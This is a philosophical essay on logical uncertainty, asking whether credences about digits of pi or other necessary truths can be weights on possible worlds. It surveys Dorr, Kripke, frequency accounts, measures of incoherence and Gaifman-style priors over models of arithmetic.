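Dorr agrees that small differences grow but draws the opposite conclusion. In the best deterministic theories in physics, the later state of the world depends continuously on the earlier one. So if the past is finite, another lawful world will stay as close to ours as we like, for as long as we like, if its starting state is close enough to the actual one. Among the worlds that stay very close to ours until a roulette wheel spins, tiny differences in the starting state grow into large differences in where the ball lands, so Dorr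 thinks we have strong reason to believe that, for each number on the wheel, the ball lands on it in some of these worlds.

Continuity alone doesn't prove this last part, since the ball might in principle land the same way in all the nearby worlds. Dorr bases his confidence partly on what he calls the Independence Conjecture, according to which the world's large-scale future is approximately independent of its large-scale past, given its present large-scale state. He doesn't expect anyone to prove this soon, even for a toy system, but the success of statistical mechanics is evidence for it. Some events would also require bigger changes to the past than a different roulette result would. For a large comet to have hit Washington yesterday, its path would have had to be very different for weeks or perhaps years.

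A coin is much more like a roulette wheel than a comet. If Dorr is right, there is a lawful world where everything looked the same until the toss and then the coin landed tails. A person could live there and, with the box closed, be unable to tell it from the heads world, so these two worlds are the pair that Ape in the coat asked for.

The best reason for treating the coin and the digit differently is that physical laws don't fix the starting state. A physical theory of the kind Dorr describes supplies a function that takes a starting state and a length of time and returns a later state. A formula for pi has no starting state to vary, and the definition of pi fixes every decimal. Dorr illustrates how much freedom the starting state gives by imagining that puffs of air type out *Hamlet* on his keyboard. Each letter requires the positions and speeds of the air molecules to take particular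 values in some finite number of decimal places, which always leaves infinitely many more to adjust for the next letter.

The reply that physics is mathematics too doesn't help, because someone betting on a coin doesn't know its starting state, while someone betting on pi already has everything needed for the calculation.

### Showing that a world exists and producing it

Ape in the coat could accept all of this and point out that nobody has produced a tails world. Dorr argues only that one exists. To produce one, someone would have to write down the state of the early universe to an enormous number of decimal places, which Dorr says people can't do.

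Mathematicians are familiar with the difference between proving that something exists and producing it. Another answer in the thread describes tests that cryptographers use on numbers with thousands of digits. For each test, the tester chooses a smaller number. A prime passes whatever the choice, but a composite number fails for at least three-quarters of the possible choices. A number that fails must therefore be composite, even though the tester doesn't know its factors.

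If we have to produce the alternative world, the coin does no better than pi, and Ape in the coat is right that people apply this requirement selectively. If we only need good reason to think that a consistent world exists, the coin meets the requirement and the false answer about pi doesn't. This second requirement seems more sensible. Cohen (2008), in *Kripke*, summarises the philosopher Saul Kripke's view that a possible world is a way things might have been, not a place that someone could see through a telescope or visit. On this view, we specify the tails world just by saying that the coin landed tails. We don't need to describe every molecule, provided that the coin might have landed that way.

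Because there is a consistent world where the coin lands tails and all the bettor's evidence holds, she can suppose tails without the risk of explosion that comes with supposing a false digit. She doesn't need to know anything about that world beyond its existence.

### A universe with sixteen states

A universe small enough to list in full makes it easier to see what each side has got right. At every moment its state is a whole number from 0 to 15. To get the next state, multiply the current one by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. The starting state is the seed, and the result is "heads" if the fifth value after the seed is 8 or more. Here are four of the sixteen possible histories:

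| Seed | The next five values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 | tails |
| 7 | 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 | heads |
| 8 | 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 | heads |
| 9 | 0, 3, 2, 13, 4 | tails |

This universe is deterministic in Lewis's sense. No two states lead to the same next state, so two histories that agree at any step agree at every step. The histories from seeds 6 and 7 differ at every step.

Someone who doesn't know the seed has sixteen consistent histories to consider. Seeds 1, 4, 7, 8, 10, 11, 13 and 14 give heads and the other eight give tails, so with equal weights the probability of heads is one half. We can use the same list to answer questions that nobody thought of when drawing it up. For example, the fourth value is at least 8 in five of the eight heads histories, so the probability of that, given heads, is 5/8.

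Now suppose she learns that the seed is 7. Only the second row of the table is left, and its result is heads. But if she hasn't done the multiplication, she is exactly as unsure as before. She still values a ticket that pays $10 on tails at about $5, although no history with seed 7 gives tails.

Supposing tails is now a problem for her. If the fifth value were 5, the fourth would have to be 10, because no other state leads to 5. Working backwards gives a seed of 6, but she knows that the seed was 7. She could avoid this by supposing a small miracle, in which the values run 6, 1, 8, 11 as before and then jump to 2 where the rule requires 10. That history is consistent, but it breaks the rule once, and her question was what the rule gives when it starts from 7.

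The people who demand worlds are therefore right that the two situations really differ. There are eight consistent tails histories when the seed is unknown and none when it is known. The difference doesn't depend on anyone's ability to construct histories, because anyone with a pencil can construct every history in this universe. The difference matters as soon as she asks what else would be true if the result were tails. Ape in the coat treats questions of that kind, such as the probability of P=NP given an odd digit of pi, as a separate and more complex problem than not knowing a digit. They are more complex, but when the seed is unknown she can answer them from the sixteen histories without extra work. When the seed is known, she can't use the histories to answer them for tails.

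But the difference doesn't affect how unsure she is or what she should pay for a ticket before doing the sum, and she may not be able to see it at all. Suppose the rule is to multiply by 4 instead of 5. Applying it twice to a seed x gives 4(4x + 3) + 3, which is 16x + 15, and the remainder after dividing by 16 is always 15. Every value from the second onwards is therefore 15, so the result is heads whatever the seed. A person who doesn't know the seed and hasn't noticed this would still say one half. She would think that her doubt was about the seed, which is an ordinary empirical matter, and that half of the possible seeds would give tails, when in fact none would.

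When we toss a real coin, we are closer to her position than we usually admit. Nobody has surveyed the histories that physical law allows and found that the coin lands tails in half of them. People are confident that worlds where it lands tails exist, and in about the right proportion, because of what they have seen other coins do and what they believe about coins in general. As with the digit, they assign a probability of one half before they have any list of worlds.

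### Necessary truths that people discover by observation

Even outside toy universes, a doubt can seem empirical when no possible world would make it correct. Kripke argued that water is H₂O in every possible world, because a liquid with a different chemical make-up wouldn't be water, however similar it was. But nobody could have discovered that water is H₂O just by thinking. *Kripke on Epistemic* (2023) describes his central thesis as the claim that some necessarily true propositions can be known only from empirical evidence.

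One short argument that water is necessarily H₂O relies on the principle that if a and b are the same thing, then whatever is true of a is true of b. In the preface to *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke recalls that this principle had seemed to him as self-evident as the law of contradiction. H₂O is necessarily H₂O, so if water and H₂O are the same thing, then water is necessarily H₂O too.

A chemist in 1770, when most people still thought water was an element, might have given a credence of one half to "water is a compound". If Kripke is right, this claim is true in every possible world, so its probability is 1 by the same argument that applied to the digits of pi. Yet the chemist's doubt was reasonable, and she needed laboratory experiments to remove it, not more computing power.

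Examples like this strengthen Ape in the coat's case considerably. If a credence makes no sense without a possible world where the claim is false, then some ordinary scientific doubts make no sense either, just like doubts about pi. These examples also show that uncertainty about necessary truths isn't always logical uncertainty.

The usual reply comes from Kripke himself. The lecture notes *Kripke's Naming and Necessity* (2011) list it under "qualitatively identical situations". Water couldn't have been anything but H₂O, but another liquid could have fallen as rain, filled the lakes and tasted the same. In a world where that liquid was an element, a chemist with the same experiences would have said "water is a compound" and been wrong. Our chemist can't tell whether she is in a world like that, and her credence that water is an element can be the weight she puts on such worlds. Kripke also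 discussed a wooden table, which couldn't have been made of ice, although someone could have been looking at an indistinguishable ice table.

To do the same thing with pi, we would need a consistent world where someone with all the bettor's experiences says "the googolth digit of pi is odd" and is right if we are wrong, or wrong if we are right. Ape in the coat's suggestion about mishearing the question is better than it looks at first, because it supplies such a world. Perhaps the question was really about a different digit, which has the other parity.

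But a world like that represents doubt about which question somebody asked. The bettor can remove this doubt by rereading the question, and she will still be just as unsure about the digit. She needs a world where some other number plays the role of pi, as the other liquid plays the role of water. That number would have to be the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter on a flat surface, and satisfy the formula she could use to calculate pi. The chemist has consistent worlds to be unsure about because many liquids could fall as rain and fill the lakes, but only one number satisfies the formula, and its googolth digit is the same in every world.

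## Accounts of probability that do without worlds

No consistent world has a different pi, but this is a problem for the bettor only if a credence is a weight on worlds, which was step 1 of the argument for alternative mathematical worlds. People who reject step 1 have tried to replace worlds with other digits, other random quantities, sentences or betting prices. Any replacement has to give an unknown digit a usable probability, and some of them still rely on worlds.

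### Other digits instead of other worlds

The repeated-trials account, mentioned earlier among the objections to step 1, comes from a LessWrong essay about what a probability is a map of. A town map that shows where the buildings stand, but not what people use them for, fits every town with the same layout. It leaves the buildings' uses open without depicting several towns, and the essay's author thinks probabilities work the same way. The author replaces the set of worlds with a function that gives one outcome to each trial of an experiment, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The outcomes must be statistically independent, and for a coin, the probability of heads is the share of trials that come up heads.

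Which tosses count as trials depends on what the person knows. If, for all she knows, her coin could have any bias or none, the trials are tosses of every such kind of coin. Biases in opposite directions cancel out, so the probability of heads is 1/2. When she learns that the coin is biased, she drops the fair coins, and when she learns that one side comes up twice as often as the other, she drops all but two kinds. The probability stays at 1/2 until she learns that heads is the favoured side, when it becomes 2/3.

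The essay treats a digit of pi in the same way. Checking one digit repeatedly always gives the same result, but so would tossing one coin repeatedly in exactly the same conditions. So the trials are checks of all the digits about which she has exactly the same information. Roughly half of those digits are odd, so her probability that the digit is odd is one half. If she then learns that it isn't 0, she excludes the zeros and the probability rises to 5/9.

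Traditional frequentists, who take probabilities to be frequencies in repeated experiments, wouldn't go this far. As Arbital's *Probability interpretations* explains, they think it is nonsense to give a probability to the 98,765th decimal of pi being 0. They may accept that a random number generator has a 10% probability of picking a position where the decimal is 0. But that 10% is about the generator, and it measures ordinary possible worlds where the generator picks different positions and pi stays the same. The essay has no generator, so it has to rely on the bettor's ignorance instead. As far as she can tell, her digit is no different from the others.

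The probability then depends on which other cases she compares hers with. Primes show this better than digits. Among numbers close to a large number N, about one in ln N (the natural logarithm of N) is prime. For a particular number near 10¹⁰⁰, this gives a probability of about 1/230. If she notices that the number is odd, she should compare it only with other odd numbers, and the probability doubles to about 1/115. If she adds up the digits and finds that it isn't a multiple of 3, the probability rises to about 1/77, and if it doesn't end in 5 either, to about 1/61. The account does well here because it can represent what she learns from each of these small calculations, which the standard theory could not.

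However, she also knows exactly which number it is. If she used all her evidence, the class would contain only that number, and the share of primes in it would be 0 or 1. The essay's author answers that a position such as 1,253,725,569 is irrelevant until she learns something about the digit there. Asked for a general rule, the author recommends the smallest generalisation that still lets her model her uncertainty. She would go through the digits one at a time and include each one she knows as much about as the digit in question.

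This works for pi, since all she knows about a remote digit is its position. It is much less helpful for the Riemann hypothesis, because no other conjecture has quite the same evidence behind it. She could compare it with conjectures that have survived for more than a century, or with ones that held in their first trillion cases, and the two groups may well have different records. If she chooses between them by asking which conjectures are about as likely to be true as this one, she is already using the credence she wanted the group to provide.

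Even for pi, it isn't clear that the one half comes from the trials. Nobody has proved that half of the unknown digits are odd. That is itself a mathematical claim with a fixed answer, so her doubt about it needs a probability too. The share of odd digits also depends on the order of the trials. If there are infinitely many unknown digits of each parity, she could list them as odd, odd, even, odd, odd, even and so on, and the share of odd ones would settle at two thirds. In practice, she is extrapolating from the digits that people have computed, or relying on having no reason to favour either parity. Her credence would be just as reasonable if odd digits became rare somewhere beyond the known ones.

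Requiring trials to be independent causes a related difficulty. With the coin that favours an unknown side two to one, the probability of two heads in a row is ½ × 4/9 + ½ × 1/9 = 5/18. This is higher than the 1/4 for independent tosses with a probability of 1/2, because the first head is evidence about the bias. She can get the right answer by making each trial a choice of coin followed by two tosses, but then she needs to know in advance how much of the sequence to include in a trial. Similarly, if the next thousand digits of pi all turned out odd, she ought to raise her credence that the one after them is odd, but she can't do that if she treats each digit as an independent trial.

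Still, none of these problems requires a world where mathematics is different. The alternatives to her digit being odd are other digits that really are even. This is an advantage over impossible worlds, but it makes it harder to ask what else is true if the digit is odd. She can look at neighbouring pairs to find out how often one odd digit follows another, but she can't find out how often P=NP is true when the googolth digit is odd, because there is only one googolth digit and P=NP doesn't vary from trial to trial.

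### A statistician who avoids knowing too much

I. J. Good imagined a statistician with an assistant, the Statistician's Stooge, who sees all the data but reports only what the statistician has asked for. Rational people are supposed to use all their evidence, so the statistician can't ignore what she knows, but she can arrange not to learn some things in the first place. Seidenfeld and colleagues show how this arrangement might give someone a coherent probability for a decimal digit of pi.

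Their statistician knows that pi begins 3.14159 but doesn't know the sixth decimal. She also knows that a square with its corners on a circle of radius r has area 2r², while the circle has area πr². So a random point in the circle lands in the square with probability 2/π. Long division gives her 0.6366 followed by either a 1 or a 2. She therefore doesn't know the value of this probability precisely enough to tell whether to pay 63.662 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the point lands in the square. That price is slightly too high, with an expected loss of about 23 cents on a million tickets.

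The Stooge now draws a circle of radius √2 around the origin, which puts the corners of the square at (±1, ±1). The Stooge can then tell whether a random point is in the square just by checking whether both coordinates are between −1 and 1. For each point, the Stooge tells the statistician whether it landed in a region called S, but not that S is the inscribed square. As far as she knows, S could be any region constructible in the circle with ruler and compass. She therefore doesn't know θ, the chance of a point landing in S, and begins by spreading her credence about it evenly from 0 to 1.

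In the example, the Stooge draws 10¹⁶ points, and a fraction 0.63661977236 of them land in S. By Bayes' theorem, the statistician is now more than 99.9% sure that θ is between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge, who knows that θ is 2/π, can divide 2 by each of these limits to get limits for pi, 3.14159296 and 3.14159202. Every number between them has 2 as its sixth decimal. The Stooge therefore reports that the statistician's probability that the sixth decimal of pi is 2 is at least 0.999.

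The data probably don't come from a real sample. A sample of this size would typically miss 2/π by about 5 × 10⁻⁹, but this one matches it to eleven decimal places. Drawing it would also take almost four months at a billion points a second. The method is still statistically sound, and it uses only ordinary updating on random events.

Seidenfeld and colleagues object that the statistician has no clear way to choose a substitute quantity that reflects what she knows about pi and what she has overlooked. For example, she knows five decimals of pi, so she can be certain that 2/π is between 0.636618 and 0.636621. But if she starts by spreading her credence evenly over θ, she gives that range about two or three chances in a million. This makes no practical difference after 10¹⁶ points, but after 100 points, 64 of them in S, she would put θ at about 0.64, give or take 0.05. The Stooge would have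 to translate this into a value of pi somewhere between 2.9 and 3.4, even though she already knew five decimals.

She could put all her credence on the narrow range from the beginning, but she has no reason to unless she knows that S is the inscribed square. If she knows that, θ is 2/π in every state, and any doubt about it is incoherent again. The Stooge can't ignore the fact that S is the inscribed square either, because it determines which points count as landing in S.

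The worlds in this approach are ordinary ones where the Stooge chose some other region, and pi has the same decimals in all of them. This is very similar to the suggestion that the bettor might have misheard which digit somebody asked about. The statistician is unsure which region the Stooge is using, and she doesn't know that the region has anything to do with pi. The Stooge does know, and so can't coherently have a probability of .999 about the sixth decimal. So nobody in the example coherently holds the credence that the method was supposed to justify.

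### Fair prices that don't cover everything

Other writers relax the rules of probability so that the bettor can keep her doubt about pi itself. In the usual theory, anyone who gives probabilities to A and to B must also give one to "A and B", and logically equivalent sentences must get the same probability. Seidenfeld and colleagues call such requirements closure conditions and discuss four ways to weaken them.

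The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti based probability on prices. In his betting game, a Bookie announces a price p(X) for each random variable X on a list. A Gambler then chooses a stake α for each of finitely many of them. In state ω, the Bookie receives

α[X(ω) − p(X)],

so a positive α makes the Bookie buy X at the announced price and a negative α makes the Bookie sell it. The prices are incoherent if the Gambler can choose stakes that guarantee at least some fixed profit in every state. That is the general form of a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that prices are coherent exactly when there is a single probability distribution under which every price is the expected value of its variable. (This distribution has to obey the addition rule for finitely many events, but not necessarily for infinitely many.)

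The Bookie has to price only the claims on the list and the bets that can be built by adding and scaling bets on them. Suppose the list contains two claims about a digit from a random-number table. "The digit is odd" has a price of 0.5 and "the digit is prime" (2, 3, 5 or 7) has a price of 0.4. A ticket that pays $1 for each true claim must then cost 90 cents, or the Gambler could make a certain profit by trading it against the two separate tickets. But these prices don't determine the price of a ticket on "odd and prime", which could be anything from 0 to 40 cents. With "and", "or" and "not", we can build sixteen events from the two claims, and only six have a definite price. These are the two claims, their negations, the event that must happen and the event that can't.

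This freedom doesn't help much with pi. The Bookie may leave "the googolth digit is odd" off the list, but if the Bookie prices it, any price between 0 and 1 allows a Dutch book, because the definition of a sure loss still refers to a set of states, and pi is the same in all of them.

The Bookie could instead announce two prices, a maximum for buying and a minimum for selling, and refuse to trade at prices between them. Statisticians have studied such pairs for more than half a century. For a bet on a digit of pi, the prices are coherent only if the bet's true value, 0 or 1, is at least the buying price and at most the selling price. A Bookie who doesn't know the digit can be sure of this only by offering to buy at 0 and sell at 1, which amounts to not betting.

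### Limits on what a person must work out

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, weakens closure at a different point. Garber's reasoner must respect "and", "or" and "not" but doesn't have to analyze the sentences they connect. The reasoner can treat "The digit is odd" as a single letter, O, and "The axioms of arithmetic entail O" as another, L. Propositional logic doesn't require either letter to have probability 0 or 1. Garber adds a condition that excludes the case where the axioms are true and entail O but O is false.

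Suppose a person is certain of the axioms and knows that they settle every digit. She assigns probability one half to "L and O" and one half to "neither L nor O". If she finds a proof that the digit is odd, she learns L, and updating on it in the usual way raises her credence in O from one half to 1. Garber's approach therefore gives at least a partial answer to Savage's question about learning from thought.

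The worlds are still there, though, as the lines of a truth table. The person divides her credence between two of these lines, and one of them describes a mathematical impossibility. She doesn't have to specify the next digit on that line unless she adds a sentence letter for it.

Seidenfeld and colleagues think such rules still demand too much. Garber's reasoner must be certain of every tautology, meaning every sentence that is true just because of how it uses "and", "or" and "not". The truth table for a sentence with 300 different letters has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ lines. Shortcuts sometimes exist, but no known method is always quick. So even if she doesn't have to know the digits of pi, she must know the answers to some puzzles that are just as far beyond her.

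*Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (Gaifman, 2004) restricts the rules of inference, so that logically equivalent sentences don't automatically get the same probability. In 1644, for example, Marin Mersenne listed 2⁶⁷ − 1 as a prime. It is composite, and this follows from the axioms of arithmetic just as 1 + 1 = 2 does. With suitably limited rules, a reader of Mersenne could be certain that 1 + 1 = 2 and still think that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is probably prime.

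But people don't overlook consequences according to a rule. A tired mathematician can miss a two-line inference and immediately see one that takes ten pages to write down. Whatever limits a theory sets on reasoning, a person will probably fall short of them in some cases and exceed them in others.

Hacking's proposal avoids this objection because it requires a person to respect only the implications she has proved. The possibilities become epistemic, and she doesn't need to specify them as complete worlds.

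Hacking's account makes it hard to say what counts as a mistake. The person who paid $105 for tickets on a claim and its negation could say she hadn't noticed that the two were incompatible. Seidenfeld and colleagues ask what is left of the distinction between coherent and incoherent prices if that excuse is available. Hacking's defender can reply that she is incoherent once she has noticed, which seems right. But then a Dutch book isn't enough to show that her prices are irrational, because we also need to know what she had noticed when she set them.

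A further objection, from Seidenfeld and colleagues, is that none of these proposals comes with a theory of decision. Suppose the person with prices of 0.5 for "odd" and 0.4 for "prime" has to choose between $3 in cash and a ticket that pays $10 if the digit is both. The ticket is worth anything from nothing to $4, depending on the probability that the digit is both. De Finetti lets her leave that probability unspecified, but she still has to choose between the ticket and the cash.

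### Measuring incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues prefer to admit that doubts about mathematics are incoherent and ask how incoherent they are. De Finetti's test shows only whether probabilities are coherent. If someone rounds three equal probabilities of 1/3 to two decimal places, they add up to 0.99, which is incoherent. Rounding them to ten places is also incoherent, but it would be strange to treat the two errors as equally serious.

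To compare them, we divide the Gambler's guaranteed profit by an escrow, which is roughly the money at risk. The profit alone isn't enough, because doubling every stake doubles it. For a single bet, the Bookie's escrow is the most the Bookie could lose on it. For several bets, the escrow is at most the sum of these amounts.

Suppose a Bookie will pay 60, 70 and 20 cents for tickets on the three horses in a race, each worth $1 if its horse wins. The Gambler sells all three tickets for $1.50 and pays out $1, for a certain profit of 50 cents. Dividing this by the $1.50 the Bookie had at risk gives a rate of loss of 1/3. If we divide instead by the amount the Gambler has at risk, the Gambler does better by selling only the first two tickets, which brings in $1.30 and costs at most $1. The certain profit is 30 cents, and the Gambler risked 40 cents on one ticket and 30 on the other, so the rate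 of gain is 3/7.

For the rounded probabilities, the rate of loss is about 0.005 with two decimal places and 0.00000000005 with ten. Respected statistical methods can be incoherent too. Many statisticians always choose tests with a 5% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis. With a noisy measurement, they might prefer a test with a 5% chance of that error and an 81.4% chance of missing a real effect to one with chances of 7% and 76.6%. With a precise measurement, they might prefer 5% and 8.8% to 3% and 13.1%. But if a fair coin decides which measurement they get, the two tests they prefer have average error rates of 5% and 45.1%, while the two they turned down average 5% and about 44.9%. Seidenfeld and colleagues don't think this shows that everyone who uses such tests is equally irrational.

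A digit of pi needs a different escrow. If "the digit is odd" is false, a ticket on it is worthless in every state, so a Bookie who buys it for one cent is certain to lose all the money at risk. So is a Bookie who buys it for 99 cents, and both have a rate of loss of 1. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore use a neutral escrow for such cases, which is simply the size of the stake. If a mathematical quantity has the value c and the Bookie prices it at p, the degree of incoherence is |c − p|. The table shows the difference when the digit is in fact even:

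| Price for "odd" | Rate of loss | Neutral rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |

Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that someone whose prices are incoherent can often reason as a coherent person would without making matters worse. Suppose someone hasn't divided a certain large number by 3, and she gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 to the remainders 0, 1 and 2. These add up to 0.8 instead of 1. If we treat all three remainders as open, her rate of loss is 1/11. She is then offered a $1 ticket on remainder 2, with her money back if the remainder is 1. By their theorem, any price from 50 to about 67 cents leaves her rate at 1/11. The usual formula for conditional probability gives 0.3/(0.2 + 0.3), or 60 cents, which is within that range, so she can use the formula here even though her prices are incoherent.

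But treating all three remainders as open requires three states, and only one of them is arithmetically possible, so the calculation still uses the worlds that the approach was meant to avoid. If we count only the true remainder, each of her prices is incoherent on its own, and the rate of 1/11 no longer describes her position. The price of a called-off bet also commits her only to a bet today. We need a further argument to show that she should adopt the same number after learning that the remainder isn't 1.

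The main result for pi concerns learning in the long run and does not require a Stooge. The person now knows that S is the inscribed square and that θ is 2/π, but she still spreads her credence about θ evenly from 0 to 1. Her expected value for θ is therefore one half, and her neutral rate of incoherence is about 0.137. She then draws random points and updates by Bayes' rule as if her starting credences had been coherent. Seidenfeld and colleagues prove that her credences will almost surely concentrate on 2/π and that her incoherence about θ will shrink to zero. After n points, she will typically be off by about 0.5/√n, so each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many points.

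This is an appealing answer to Savage, but it assumes that much of her mathematics is already correct. The theorem requires coherent probabilities for the data given each value of θ. It guarantees only that she will find θ, and she has to derive pi from θ herself. If she wrongly believes that the inscribed square has area r² instead of 2r², she will take θ to be 1/π and become more and more confident that pi is about 1.57. Most mathematical thinking also doesn't consist of drawing random samples. The theorem doesn't determine how much a proof about gaps between primes should affect her credence in the twin prime conjecture.

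Another problem with judging credences by |c − p| is that, for a single mathematical claim, it measures only how far the credence is from the truth. A reasoner therefore can't work out how incoherent she is without working out whether the claim is true. A lucky guess of 0.99 would count as nearly coherent, and so as better than a careful 0.5.

Averaging over many digits doesn't solve this. Suppose exactly half of a thousand unknown digits are odd, and one person prices "odd" at 0.9 for every digit while another prices it at 0.5. The first is off by 0.1 on 500 digits and by 0.9 on the other 500, so her average error is 0.5, the same as the second person's. Yet 0.9 is the worse price. Someone who knows none of the digits can sell the first person a ticket on each digit that pays $1 if the digit is odd, collect $900 in total, and pay out $500. The same trade with the second person makes no profit.

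The two look equally bad on the neutral measure because its Gambler knows pi and can therefore choose the winning side for every digit. A test that separates them has to limit what the Gambler can work out. MacFie (2017) takes this approach in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, using the theory of algorithms as well as probability to model fair bets on unproven statements. MacFie also discusses models of arbitrage, or riskless profit, in which the traders have limited computational resources.

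One application is to the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous" proofs, which would show that a result is very probably true when certainty would take too many resources. MacFie argues that such proofs would always contain a subjective element. If so, two mathematicians could read the same semi-rigorous proof and reasonably assign the theorem different credences, without either having to describe a world where the theorem is false.

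## Models of arithmetic as alternative worlds

A person whose probabilities for sentences obey the usual axioms is weighting worlds, even if she is trying to avoid worlds where mathematics is different. The logician Haim Gaifman proved this in 1964. Mathematicians already use worlds of this kind to show that a set of axioms leaves some question open, so mathematics has a few of the alternatives that the argument about pi requires.

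### Theories and models

A theory is a set of sentences, normally some axioms and everything that follows from them. Peano arithmetic is the usual theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. In it, every number has a successor, different numbers have different successors, and 0 isn't the successor of any number. It also has rules for adding and multiplying, and a principle of induction: if 0 has a property, and the successor of every number with the property also has it, then every number has it.

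A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with a meaning for "0", "successor", "plus" and "times", in which all the theory's sentences are true. The ordinary whole numbers are a model of Peano arithmetic. The four-hour clock from the earlier example isn't, because the hour after 3 is 0.

A theory is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it contains either that sentence or its negation. The set of all sentences true in a given model is complete and consistent. Conversely, every consistent theory has a model, by Gödel's completeness theorem. A complete consistent theory is a world in the strictest sense, since it settles every sentence without contradiction.

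In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) call credences coherent if they obey the usual axioms of probability even when every theorem counts as a logical truth. Gaifman showed that any such credences correspond to a measure, or distribution of weight, on the complete consistent theories that extend the mathematical axioms. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) gives a version in which one's credence in a sentence is the probability that it is true in a randomly chosen model.

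We can get credences from weighted worlds by adding up the weights of the worlds where a sentence is true. To go from credences to worlds, *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* describes how to build a random theory. Suppose the axioms leave A and B open, and a person gives 0.2 to both being true, 0.4 to A alone, 0.3 to B alone and 0.1 to neither. We put A into the theory with probability 0.6, and otherwise put in "not A". After A, we add B with probability 0.2/0.6 = 1/3. After "not A", we add B with probability 0.3/0.4 = 3/4. So B is in the theory with probability 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.5, which was her credence in it. If we go through all the sentences of the language like this, we get a complete consistent theory, and each sentence belongs to it with exactly the probability she gave it.

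So people who deny that a credence is a weight on worlds can't defend the denial just by assigning credences to sentences instead. If those credences obey the probability axioms, they can still be represented as weights on worlds, even if the worlds are only a formal device.

### A sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers and false elsewhere

Gödel showed how to represent proofs by numbers. Using his method, we can express the consistency of Peano arithmetic as a sentence of arithmetic, C, which amounts to "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove C, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Adding "not C" to the axioms then produces no contradiction, so the enlarged theory has a model.

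In that model, some object satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". It can't be an ordinary number, because we can check each of those and prove from the axioms that it codes no such proof, so it must come after all of them. Models like this begin with 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by objects that counting never reaches. These extra objects still obey the rules for adding and multiplying, and each is either even or odd, but not both, because induction proves this for everything in the model.

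This is a genuine alternative world, and ordinary probability theory works with it. Someone who is 90% sure of C can assign 10% probability to models where C is false. Yuan explains that if she later accepts that Peano arithmetic is consistent, she discards those models in the usual way. She can also ask what else is true if C is false, without risking explosion.

A model of Peano arithmetic that contains a "proof" of 0 = 1 may not be the world that someone who doubts the system's consistency has in mind. She is probably worried that somebody will write down a derivation of 0 = 1, and if that could happen, Peano arithmetic would have no models at all. The "proof" in the model has a length that isn't an ordinary number, so nobody could ever write it out. The models represent uncertainty about which of them is the true system of natural numbers, which is a rather unusual thing to be unsure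 about.

### Choosing the weights

Gaifman's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each world should get. In *Logical Prior Probability*, Demski (2012) proposes building theories by drawing sentences at random from a simple grammar, which produces short sentences more often. The process never stops, and it discards any sentence that contradicts those already kept. A theorem can't contradict anything consistent with the axioms, so it eventually joins the theory with probability 1. The prior probability of any other sentence is its chance of joining the theory. The variant in *Inductive Coherence* draws random programs that print sentences, so one short program can contribute infinitely many axioms.

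Demski's method handles statistical evidence badly. *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* (Hahn 2013), a note from a MIRI workshop, credits this objection to Paul Christiano. Suppose a person learns that exactly nine of ten otherwise unrelated sentences are true. Her credence in each should be 0.9. But if one sentence is much shorter than the others, the method will probably reach it first and be as likely to draw its negation as the sentence itself, so the sentence gets a probability of about one half. In Hahn's own example, which has 10¹⁰⁰ sentences, the method treats those with short descriptions as likely exceptions to any general trend.

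In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) want a prior that can learn general laws. They require the probability of "every number has property F" to be the limit of the probabilities of "0 has F", "0 and 1 have F", and so on, a condition they name after Gaifman. A reasoner who sees more and more instances can then approach certainty about the law, which Demski's prior doesn't guarantee. They also want to avoid giving probability 0 to anything possible, because updating by Bayes' theorem can never raise a probability of 0. If a reasoner's existing beliefs cover only some sentences, Hutter and colleagues extend them to the rest by minimum relative entropy, departing as little as possible from the prior. For example, if the four combinations of A and B start with equal weight and the reasoner then sets the probability of A to 0.8, the two combinations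 in which A is true get 0.4 each and the other two get 0.1 each.

Hutter and colleagues found that the first two requirements can't both hold at full strength. They conflict over the consistency sentence C, which is a claim about every number. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, each instance of C is a theorem, so the rule about limits gives C a probability of 1. But "not C" also has a model, so the other requirement gives it a probability above 0. Hutter and colleagues keep the rule about limits and weaken the other requirement.

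That choice is a problem for anyone who wants alternative worlds. In the plain language of arithmetic, once the axioms have probability 1, the rule about limits removes every world where a general claim fails only because of objects beyond the ordinary numbers. The only complete theory left is the truth about the ordinary numbers, so a prior that is good at learning mathematical laws gives no probability to worlds where C is false.

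Christiano instead gives up some consistency. The abstract of his 2014 report, published by MIRI, describes a practical algorithm for assigning probabilities to sentences and updating them on observations. He writes that the main difficulty is relaxing the logical constraints enough for a limited reasoner without losing useful inferences. According to Hahn, he had suggested at the workshop choosing the coherent credences that maximise a quantity resembling entropy, in which short sentences count for more. The Alignment Forum post *maximize worst case bayes score* proposes choosing the credences that would score best if an adversary saw them and then picked the model that gave them the worst score, though its author prefers Demski's prior.

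### Why a digit is the same in every model

The choice of coherent prior makes no difference to the probability that a digit of pi has a given value. Every model of Peano arithmetic starts with a copy of the ordinary numbers, with the usual sums and products. Calculating a digit takes only a finite number of those sums and products, so the digit is the same in every model.

Let N be the whole number made from the digits of pi up to the one in question. That digit is even exactly when N is even. For the sixth decimal, N is 3,141,592, and the equation 3,141,592 = 2 × 1,570,796 holds in every model, including those where C is false. The googolth digit requires the same kind of calculation, but a far longer one.

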